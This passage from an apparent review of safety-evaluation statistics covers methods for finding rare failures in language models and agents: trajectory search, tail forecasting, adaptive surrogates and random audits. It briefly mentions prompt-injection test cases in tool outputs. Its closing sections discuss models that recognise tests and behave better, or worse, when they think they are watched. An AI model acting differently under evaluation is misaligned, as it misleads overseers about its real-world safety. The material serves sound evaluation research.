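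Some of these failures may be due to faulty questions. One was on a question about whether a person who had memorised the picture could finish a jigsaw puzzle in total darkness, which people could reasonably answer either way. The researchers checked 80 generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. They argue that its mistakes led them to undercount failures, because the target model often made the same mistake and was marked correct. But they sampled from all the generated questions, and doubtful ones are probably more common among the recorded failures.

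An agent can also fail on a prompt that it usually handles safely, because each run may follow a different trajectory, or sequence of model outputs and tool results. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search the possible trajectories with a method called BOA. The evaluator first fixes the model, its sampling settings, the prompt, the tools and the judge. BOA then searches, ignoring trajectories that are too unlikely compared with a typical one of the same length.

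The safety score is the share of the remaining probability that leads to safe trajectories. If $\mathcal T$ is the set of trajectories that are likely enough to count,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal T,\; r \text{ safe}} \Pr(r)}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal T} \Pr(r)}.$$

Suppose that three trajectories count, with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and only the last is unsafe. The score is $9/10 = 0.9$.

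However, the experiments use the same name for a different quantity, the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge considered safe. In this example, that fraction would be 2/3, because the unlikely trajectory counts as much as the likely ones. BOA is also designed to follow branches that look unsafe. An agent with a reported score of 0.9 could therefore fail in far fewer than 10% of ordinary runs.

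BOA expands the model's output four tokens at a time. It first explores many beginnings, then concentrates on the branches that look least safe. Lin and colleagues applied it to four models with public weights, using 72 prompts from an agent benchmark and up to ten minutes per prompt. They compared it with the benchmark's usual method, a single run with greedy decoding.

BOA found unsafe trajectories for some prompts that all four models had passed in the ordinary test. Llama-3.1 70B did best on this group, with an average score of 0.88. It is unclear how many prompts that average covers, because the sampling scheme Lin and colleagues describe would give 48 prompts in total, not 72. The search for this model also generated only about 1,100 tokens per prompt, compared with 12,800 for Qwen2.5 32B, so a longer search might have found more failures.

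These results do not show that BOA finds more unsafe behaviour than repeated sampling would with the same number of tokens. For most of the models, BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, so that comparison would take little compute.

Evaluators can also choose configurations to compare and use BOA to search the trajectories within each one. In seven cases where a tool's output contained hidden malicious instructions, specifically warning Llama-3.1 8B not to trust such text raised its score from 0.40 to 0.83. A more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33, although the same reminder helped the other three models. These differences are tentative because there were only seven cases.

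### Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

A test of 100 prompts will probably miss the most dangerous of the million prompts that users later send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The basic relation follows from one assumption about the tail. Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and define $s = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the extreme upper tail is close to exponential. If that holds for $s$, then for large $u$

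$$\Pr(s > u) = e^{\,b - a u},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that evaluators estimate from the most dangerous prompts in the test. The level that about one prompt in $n$ exceeds is the $u_n$ for which this probability equals $1/n$. Taking logarithms gives

$$u_n = \frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Let $p_n$ be the harm probability at that level. Since $-\log p = e^{-s}$,

$$-\log p_n = e^{-b/a}\, n^{-1/a}.$$

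The negative logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks as the number of prompts grows, following a power law. In a hypothetical case, it halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Harm probability that about one prompt exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 32% |

Evaluators who had tested 1,000 prompts could estimate the first two rows and forecast the rest. A probability of 0.000001% is too small for them to measure by counting failures, but they could calculate it for one exact harmful text by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the text. In this example, none of the tested prompts would look dangerous, but the evaluators would forecast that the worst of a million prompts would produce harm about a third of the time.

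The forecast applies only if the deployment resembles the test. If all the test prompts are short, their tail contains no information about a failure that begins at 40,000 tokens. Drawing configurations from real use would help, but not enough if the failure region is small. If the region accounts for 0.1% of use, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. The extrapolation would then depend entirely on how the model behaves elsewhere.

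### Applying these methods to settings

ProEval's method of learning from earlier models could also work for settings if evaluators replaced its prompts with configurations. Suppose that earlier models' failure rates averaged 2% at both 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 4 points at each length and a correlation of 0.8 between them. If a new model fails 12% of the time at 100,000 tokens, its predicted failure rate at 200,000 is $2 + 0.8 \times (12-2) = 10\%$, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

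Learned relations of this kind could also represent an abrupt change in behaviour. If earlier models often changed abruptly between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, results at those two lengths would be only weakly correlated, so a safe result at one would do little to raise the surrogate's estimate of safety at the other. A kernel that depends only on distance would treat the two results as closely related. The main obstacle is that somebody would first have to test many earlier models at closely spaced lengths. *M3-Test* found that other models' failures were a better guide than a covering array, which suggests that the effort could be worthwhile.

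Testing other temperatures may require fewer new runs than testing other settings. If a model's weights are public, evaluators can store its scores for each token that BOA explores and recalculate the probability of every trajectory at another temperature. For example, if an unsafe branch depends on one choice between two tokens and has a 1% probability at temperature 0.7, the softmax formula gives 3.9% at temperature 1 and 0.002% at 0.3. Changing the context or tools changes the scores, so it would require new runs.

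One version of Kher and colleagues' method compares two systems, which could be one model at two context lengths on either side of a suspected cliff. It selects the prompts that should reveal most about the difference and runs both systems on each. In a simulation with 50 prompts and only 25 runs per system, it identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. Selecting prompts separately for each system raised this to 92%, but the two systems were then usually tested on different mixtures of prompts.

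The closest precedent for a surrogate over settings is the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to the number of examples in the context and the strength of activation steering, but they did not use it to choose what to test next. Researchers could try that step on existing results, without running new tests. For example, they could hide most of the results from Prasad and Pal's 161 configurations of model, precision and temperature, reveal them one at a time as an adaptive method selects them, and count how many it needs to find the configurations with results above a chosen limit.

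## When do adaptive methods miss failures?

Adaptive methods miss failures mainly when nothing in the earlier results points to the part of the configuration space that contains the failure. A surrogate may then predict with little uncertainty that this untested region is safe, and the search may stop without testing it. Engineers have measured such misses on test problems with known failure probabilities. Language models add further difficulty because a company may change the model or its software during testing, and because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

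### Regions that the search never learns

A system that fails when any one of its components fails can have several separate failure regions. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, compared how well different searches learn all of them. In each repetition, the searches used the same initial tests, kind of Gaussian process and stopping rule, and differed only in how they chose the next test. AK-MCS chose from a fixed pool of random candidates, while the other methods looked anywhere in the space for the point with the best score. One of them, L-BFGS-B, moves towards higher scores from several starting points.

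Yeh counted a region as learned if the surrogate's estimate of its probability was between half and twice the true value. The three test problems each had four regions and either 2 or 20 inputs. Hill climbing failed to learn at least one region in 59 of 60 runs. AK-MCS did much better, but in 5 of 60 runs it stopped while one of the regions was still untested.

Across all the search methods, 198 runs ended with an unlearned region, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability. This is partly because every unlearned region's estimate was less than half its true value, so the total could be right only if the estimates for other regions were too high, and those were usually slightly low as well. When the searches chose one test at a time on the three problems, the median estimate was 67% of the true value with an unlearned region and 99% without one, and the lowest estimate was 6%.

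The stopping rule caught most of these runs but not all. It adds up the surrogate's own chances of misclassifying each candidate and compares the sum with the number of predicted failures:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_x \Phi(-U(x))}{\text{number of candidates predicted to fail}}.$$

The search stops when $\hat\varepsilon$ is 2% or less in two consecutive rounds. Of the 198 runs that missed a region, 181 ran out of budget before meeting this rule. The other 17 met it with estimates that were only 38% to 89% of the true value. Another 470 runs met it after learning every region, so about 3.5% of the runs that met the rule had missed a region. Running out of budget is a poor warning sign, because 992 runs that had learned every region also ran out.

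The rule can stop a search too early. Suppose a search covers 10,000 language model configurations, and 350 of them exceed a 5% limit on the failure rate: 200 in a region the search has found and 150 in one it has not. For each of the 150, the surrogate predicts a failure rate of 1% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. They are therefore four standard deviations below the limit, and together they add only 0.005 expected errors. If all the other candidates add 2, $\hat\varepsilon$ is 1.0% and the search stops after finding 57% of the unsafe configurations.

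The standard deviation can be this small because it depends on the kernel and the positions of the tests, not on what happens in the untested region. If results have changed slowly across the configurations tested so far, the fitted length scale is long, and the standard deviation stays small even for distant configurations. Running the remaining tests on the most uncertain candidates, as Booth and Renganathan do in their second stage, would not help here, because the standard deviation is already small for the 150.

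A better search for the highest score can make the estimate worse. Yeh also tested a model of a 23-bar truss that appears to have only one most likely way to fail. An evolutionary search called CMA-ES reached the best known score in 24 of 25 replayed rounds, but its median estimate was 31% of the true failure probability. AK-MCS, which uses a slightly different score, had a median of 101%. CMA-ES placed its tests close to the most likely failure point, so the surrogate mislabelled more distant parts of the failure region as safe. Yeh added the truss after seeing earlier results and treats this finding as exploratory.

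### Slopes that lead the wrong way

Subset simulation moves towards failure by repeatedly keeping the samples with the lowest values of $g(x)$. This works if the samples closest to failure early on also lead to the most likely failures. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed simple functions where those early samples do not lead to the most likely failures.

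One of them has two components and two inputs, and each input has a standard normal distribution. The system fails when either component reaches zero, so $g$ is the lower of the two values below.

| Value of the input | Component 1 (depends on input 1) | Component 2 (depends on input 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |

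Component 1 fails when its input reaches 4, and component 2 fails when its input reaches 5, which is about 110 times less likely. But component 2 falls steeply at first, reaching 0.3 when its input is 2. Component 1 doesn't fall that far until its input reaches 3.7, which is about 200 times less likely. Nearly all the samples that the method keeps therefore have a high input for component 2, and the search moves toward the less likely failure.

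If the components had been the linear functions $4-u_1$ and $5-u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the inputs, the failure boundary would have been the same, but the samples would have moved towards the likely failure. So the result depends on how $g$ behaves on the safe side of the boundary, which a tester usually does not know.

In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the method 100 times on this function, and 77 runs never reached the area with the most likely failures. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran it 10,000 times with 500 samples per step. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because some very high estimates offset many very low ones. The typical error in a single run was a factor of about 78.

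A single run of the method gives no sign that it has missed the important region. Repeating the search with new random samples can reveal this, because runs that find the region give very different estimates from runs that miss it. But if each run has a 77% chance of missing the region, there is a 27% chance that five runs will all miss it and give similar wrong estimates.

Kanjilal and Bect address this by dividing the space into directions and keeping some samples in each. A good division reduced the typical error to a factor of about 3, but the error was as large as before when one part contained the main region and half of the other. An engineer who does not know where the regions are could divide the space by the sign of each input, but ten inputs would need 1,024 parts. Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead divide the space during the search, using the samples collected so far.

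Missing a failure region does not always bias the estimated failure probability. Breitung tested a function with four equally likely failure regions and found all four in only 9 of 50 runs. He expected this to make the estimate too low. Kanjilal and Bect found no underestimation on a nearly identical function, because samples in one region can represent the others when all are equally important. This is enough for an engineer who needs only the failure probability, but an AI company that has to fix or block each region still needs to find all four.

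A search guided by a judge's harmfulness score could be misled in the same way. For example, adding role-play might quickly raise the score from 1 to 3 out of 5 and then level off, while lengthening the context with code execution might leave the score at 1 until the score jumps to 5. The search would use up its tests on role-play and could miss the more serious failure.

### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

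Importance sampling draws most of its tests from a proposal distribution centred on known failures. If the proposal leaves out a major failure region, the estimated failure probability can be far too low and still look precise. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved this for a system that has one standard normal input and fails at both extremes.

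Suppose the system fails when the input is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is 0.138%, nearly all of it from the lower region. If testers know only about the upper region and centre their proposal on 4, the chance that a draw falls below −3 is about one in a trillion. After 10,000 draws, their estimate will be close to 0.0032%, one forty-fourth of the true value. The reported standard error will be only about 2% of the estimate, and more draws would shrink it further even though the estimate is wrong.

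In an experiment with two important failure points, a method whose proposal distribution covered only one underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A method related to subset simulation underestimated it by 30–40%. A proposal distribution with two centres performed well, but choosing it required allowing for a second centre.

Keeping some draws from the ordinary distribution offers partial protection. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws in the example came from it, the chance of at least one failure below −3 would be 74%. That failure would have a weight of about 10 and would raise the estimate from about 0.003% to about 0.1%, a clear sign that the proposal has missed something.

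Arief and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They assume that making a failing input more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. Under this assumption, one safe result at 50,000 tokens with a temperature of 0.7 would rule out failures at any shorter length combined with any lower temperature. The method treats all remaining inputs as possible failures. A classifier then simplifies the boundary of that set without excluding any possible failure.

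The assumption that raising a setting or adding a tool never makes failure less likely is often false for language models. A failure may appear only in contexts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens and disappear in longer ones. A leak may stop when the agent gets a tool for requesting approval. Some models also fail less often as the temperature rises.

### Isolated regions with no clues

Failures are hardest to find when they occupy a small region surrounded by configurations that all behave alike. Suppose exactly one of 640 configurations is unsafe, each is equally likely to be the unsafe one, and enough runs at a configuration always reveal whether it is safe. The search then gets the same "safe" result from every configuration it tests until it reaches the unsafe one.

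An adaptive method chooses its next test from earlier results. If every result before the first failure must be "safe", the tester could write down the sequence of tests up to that failure in advance. A list of $n$ different configurations contains the unsafe one with probability $n/640$, whatever the order. A random list without repeats has the same probability, so the adaptive method and the random list both take 320.5 tests on average. If the method makes some choices at random, the same reasoning applies to each list it could produce.

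By contrast, if the 640 configurations lay along a line and every configuration past an unknown point were unsafe, bisection would find the boundary in about ten tests, because each result would rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. In the isolated case, a safe result rules out only the configuration tested.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this difference with a "star number". The definition starts from one hypothesis, such as "every configuration is safe", and a set of configurations. Each configuration in the set must have an alternative hypothesis that differs from the first one there and nowhere else in the set. The star number is the size of the largest set for which this is possible. For one threshold on a line it is 2, because only the two configurations next to the threshold can change separately. For an isolated failure among 640 configurations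 it is 640. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the number of tests depend on the star number.

If the failure region covers several neighbouring configurations, spreading the tests out helps, but a fixed design can spread them just as well as an adaptive method. Occasional failures in safe configurations don't help an adaptive method either if they occur at the same low rate everywhere, because they contain no information about where the region is.

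Adaptive search regains its advantage when evaluators have some clue about where failures are. A graded score or a slightly raised failure rate may indicate which direction to search when pass/fail labels do not. Earlier models' failures may also suggest where to look. A user's report can be even more useful. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that for intervals on a line, receiving a counterexample can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels one at a time. If a user reports a failure at 40,000 tokens, and evaluators know that 1,000 and 100,000 tokens are safe, 12 further tests can locate both edges of an unsafe band to within 5%. Without the report, they might never test inside the band.

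### Why smooth surrogates misrepresent jumps

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time up to 40,000 tokens and 40% of the time beyond that. Evaluators measure the rate without error at 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and get 2%, 2%, 40% and 40%. They fit a Gaussian process with a mean of 21%, a prior standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the common squared-exponential kernel $e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two lengths in doublings. The table shows the Gaussian process's predictions halfway between the tested lengths.

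| Length (tokens) | True failure rate | Predicted rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,700 | 2% | −4.4% | 2.4 |
| 35,400 | 2% | 21.0% | 2.0 |
| 70,700 | 40% | 46.4% | 2.4 |

The kernel assumes a smooth curve, so the fitted curve climbs gradually through the jump and overshoots on both sides. At 35,400 tokens, the prediction is off by more than nine times its own standard deviation. With a limit of 5%, AK-MCS would treat that length as almost certainly unsafe and test near 26,800 tokens instead, where the curve crosses 5%. That test would return 2% and move the predicted boundary towards the jump, so further tests could correct the error. If the search stopped before running them, it would report a boundary about a third too low.

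A negative predicted failure rate is a warning sign. Fitting log-odds would prevent it but would not remove the jump in the failure rate. A more general check is to leave out each test in turn, predict its result from the others, and count how often the error exceeds two standard deviations. Many such errors near one length suggest that the failure rate jumps there.

A kernel that allows rougher functions gives an uncertainty that better reflects the four test results. With $e^{-r}$, the form that Moss and colleagues used, the prediction at 35,400 tokens is still 21%, but its standard deviation rises to 13.6 points. Shortening the smooth kernel's length scale also increases the uncertainty, but does so everywhere. With a length scale of a quarter of a doubling, the standard deviation halfway between any two tests is 19.6 points, so the search would waste tests on the flat stretches.

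The deep Gaussian processes that Booth and Renganathan used avoid this compromise by stretching the inputs near a steep change. They need more computation, and they can learn where to stretch only from tests on both sides of the change. A simpler option is to partition the space and fit a separate surrogate to each part. Here, one surrogate would cover the two lengths with a 2% failure rate, and another would cover the two with a 40% rate. Neither could predict where the change occurs between 25,000 and 50,000 tokens, so evaluators would bisect that gap to find it.

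A partitioned surrogate can still miss a failure region. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tested one on Breitung's function with the misleading slope, and most runs at first underestimated the probability of failure.

### Many settings and tools

With each added setting, the same number of tests covers the space more sparsely. If every setting runs from 0 to 1, two random configurations are typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart when there are $d$ settings. With an exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between the surrogate's values at those configurations is about 0.32 for two settings and 0.08 for ten. A test therefore provides little information about most of a ten-setting space, where the surrogate has to rely on its prior.

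*Active Covering* (2021) gives a related result for finding every positive example in a pool of $n$. Random testing can waste a number of tests proportional to $n$, while the adaptive method wastes roughly $n^{(D-1)/D}$ in $D$ dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the adaptive method would waste 1,000 tests on a pool of a million in two dimensions and about 250,000 in ten.

Whether an adaptive method misses failures depends more on how many settings affect the result than on how many the testers vary. One of Yeh's problems had 100 inputs, but only two affected the result, and AK-MCS learned all four failure regions in each of 20 runs. Evaluators could use a covering array to identify the settings with visible effects and concentrate the search on those, but they would risk dropping a setting that matters only in combination with others.

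Tools cause a different problem, because a kernel needs a measure of how similar two tool sets are. An obvious choice is to count the tools on which they differ. In the earlier example, an agent leaks files if it can read them and send email but cannot ask for approval. The leaking set, file access and email, differs by one tool from each of three safe sets: file access alone, email alone, and the same pair with the approval tool. A surrogate fitted only to those three safe results would predict that the leaking set is safe too.

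Fitting a separate surrogate to each tool set would avoid wrongly treating different sets as similar, but ten optional tools would require 1,024 surrogates. It is more practical to start with a covering array over the tools, so that the first surrogate's training data include every on/off combination of any three tools, and then search the continuous settings within the tool sets that look worst. There are usually few scaffolds, so fitting a separate surrogate to each may be feasible.

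### Noisy results and mistaken judges

Many methods that tolerate noise assume that the most common result at each configuration is the correct one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* calls one version of this assumption "bounded noise". The assumption puts the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations at a 50% failure rate, as Bayesian safety validation does. A configuration that fails 30% of the time would therefore count as safe, no matter how many times it was run.

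Evaluators can avoid this by labelling a configuration only after a batch of runs. For example, they could call it unsafe if at least six of 100 runs fail. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% would then be wrongly called unsafe 1.5% of the time, and one with a true failure rate of 10% would be wrongly called safe 5.8% of the time. A search that visited 20 configurations with the 10% rate would wrongly call about one of them safe.

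Adaptive search tends to correct false alarms but not false passes. If a safe configuration fails several times by chance, the search returns to the area, and further tests show that it is safe. But if an unsafe configuration passes by chance, the search moves away and may never return. Repeating some tests in areas that the surrogate predicts are safe uses part of the budget but protects against this.

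A common formula for the noise makes the problem worse. It estimates the variance of a failure rate $\hat p$ from $n$ runs as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, which is zero when no run fails. A Gaussian process would treat 30 safe runs as proof of a zero failure rate, although the true rate could be nearly 10%. With a uniform prior, the same 30 runs give an estimated failure rate of 3.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points.

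Judge errors are more serious when they vary with a setting. If a judge detects a share $s(x)$ of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share $f(x)$ of safe ones, the measured failure rate is

$$m(x) = s(x)\,p(x) + f(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 12% at every context length and the judge never raises a false alarm. If detection falls from 76% to 25% as the text grows, as it did for the classifiers in *LongGuard*, the measured failure rate falls from 9.1% to 3.0%. With a 5% limit, the surrogate would show a boundary where none exists and classify long contexts as safe. More tests with the same judge would not correct this error.

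People therefore need to label a random sample of replies at several settings, including replies that the judge called safe. If the judge's accuracy varies, evaluators can solve the equation for $p(x)$ using separate values of $s$ and $f$ at each setting. The correction becomes unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because the judge's labels then contain little information.

### Candidate pools, coverage checks and audits

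Yeh recommends candidate pools as the default. A pool drawn from ordinary use contains points throughout the likely part of the space, so the search cannot place all its tests in a remote corner. Yeh favours a method called Kriging believer for choosing several tests at once. It picks one test, temporarily treats the surrogate's prediction as the result, updates the surrogate and picks the next. However, pools do not always prevent a search from stopping too early, since 13 of the 17 runs that did so had used them.

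Evaluators use a coverage check to see whether the tests have reached every part of the space. They might look for the candidate furthest from any test, or for tool sets and ranges of context length with very few tests. When engineers already know the separate failure regions, they can check the estimate for each one.

An adaptive method can test near a failure region and still not learn it. In Yeh's problem with 100 inputs, hill climbing tested near all four failure boundaries in 19 of 20 runs but left a region unlearned in 14 runs. Yeh recommends coverage checks but has not tested how well they work on systems whose failure regions are unknown in advance.

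The most direct check is to run some random tests and never use them to fit the surrogate or guide the search. Suppose evaluators draw 300 random configurations from the area predicted to be safe, run each one enough times to label it reliably, and find none unsafe. They can then be 95% confident that unsafe configurations make up less than about 1% of that area. This conclusion does not depend on the kernel, the learning function or the stopping rule.

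If the audit finds an unsafe configuration, evaluators should add it to the surrogate's data and resume the search. They then need new random tests for the next audit, because the surrogate has learned from the old ones.

Random audits need too many tests to be practical for very rare failures. Suppose the failure probability is 0.35%, about the level in Yeh's problem with 100 inputs, and a search misses half of it. An audit would then need roughly 1,700 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure. Audits are more practical for failure regions that fill a few per cent of the space, and evaluators can sample more heavily from configurations where a failure would do the most harm.

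### Models that change during the search

All these methods assume that a configuration's failure rate stays the same. An engineer's simulation stays fixed unless someone edits it, but a company can replace a language model, its safeguards or its serving software while outsiders are testing it. OpenAI did this during SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, when it replaced a version that rarely refused dangerous requests when tested without the classifiers. A surrogate fitted to the first version would have been badly wrong about the second version's failure rate.

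Updates during testing are especially likely to distort the results of an adaptive search, because it tests different areas at different times. Suppose that a search spends its first week on short contexts and its second on long ones, and that an update between them raises the failure rate from 2% to 10% at every length. The surrogate would wrongly show a sharp rise in failures as contexts get longer. Testing a grid in random order would spread the update's effect across all lengths, so it would look like noise.

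Unannounced changes to the servers can have the same effect. For example, Anthropic rerouted traffic in August 2025, which sent many more Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

Evaluators can detect such changes by regularly rerunning a few fixed configurations. As with prompts, a shift is easiest to see in configurations with a failure rate near 50%. If evaluators record the date and exact version with every result, they can separate the data from before and after the change.

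After an update to the AI system, evaluators can use the old surrogate's predictions as a starting point and fit a second surrogate to the difference between the old and new versions, which takes few tests if the update changed little. But an update can also create a failure region that the old version did not have, and a small correction learned from tests elsewhere would not reveal it. Evaluators therefore have to repeat random audits after each major update, even when results at the fixed configurations have not changed.

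### Models that recognise the test

A surrogate can predict test results perfectly and still be wrong about ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can tell that they are being evaluated, describes how a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The second may explain some of the harmful actions in Anthropic's capture-the-flag replays.

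Recognition can also change the shape of the failure surface if it varies with a setting. Let $a(x)$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) = a(x)\,p_{\text{aware}}(x) + (1-a(x))\,p_{\text{unaware}}(x).$$

Suppose that a model fails in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not, whatever its reasoning effort. If it recognises 20% of tests at low effort and 60% at high effort, the measured failure rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. The surrogate would then predict that more effort makes the model safer, although effort would make no difference in ordinary use. At least one current model, GPT-6 Astra, showed signs of recognising tests more often at maximum effort than at the level below.

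The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a judge model to count how often the Beam model said it was being tested, both in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak evaluation. An adaptive search that favours attack-like prompts may therefore drift towards the tests that a model recognises most easily. The report also cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

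Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, found that how well a model detects a test, how much it acts differently as a result and how controllable it is in this respect can differ substantially. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should report the different ways a model describes a test in its reasoning separately, because they affect its behaviour differently. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a high value of $a(x)$ alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

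Random audits cannot solve this problem if the audit configurations look as artificial as the rest. Evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as replays of real conversations at the settings where the surrogate predicts a boundary, or monitoring of ordinary traffic on both sides of it. Companies can gather this evidence more easily than outsiders because they hold the usage logs. When it is missing or conflicts with the tests, evaluators can use TRACE, the audit procedure in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), to narrow the safety claim to what the tests can support instead of publishing a single score. For a surrogate, that might mean claiming only that the failure rate stayed below 5% under test conditions, for one version of the model and within the range of settings tested.
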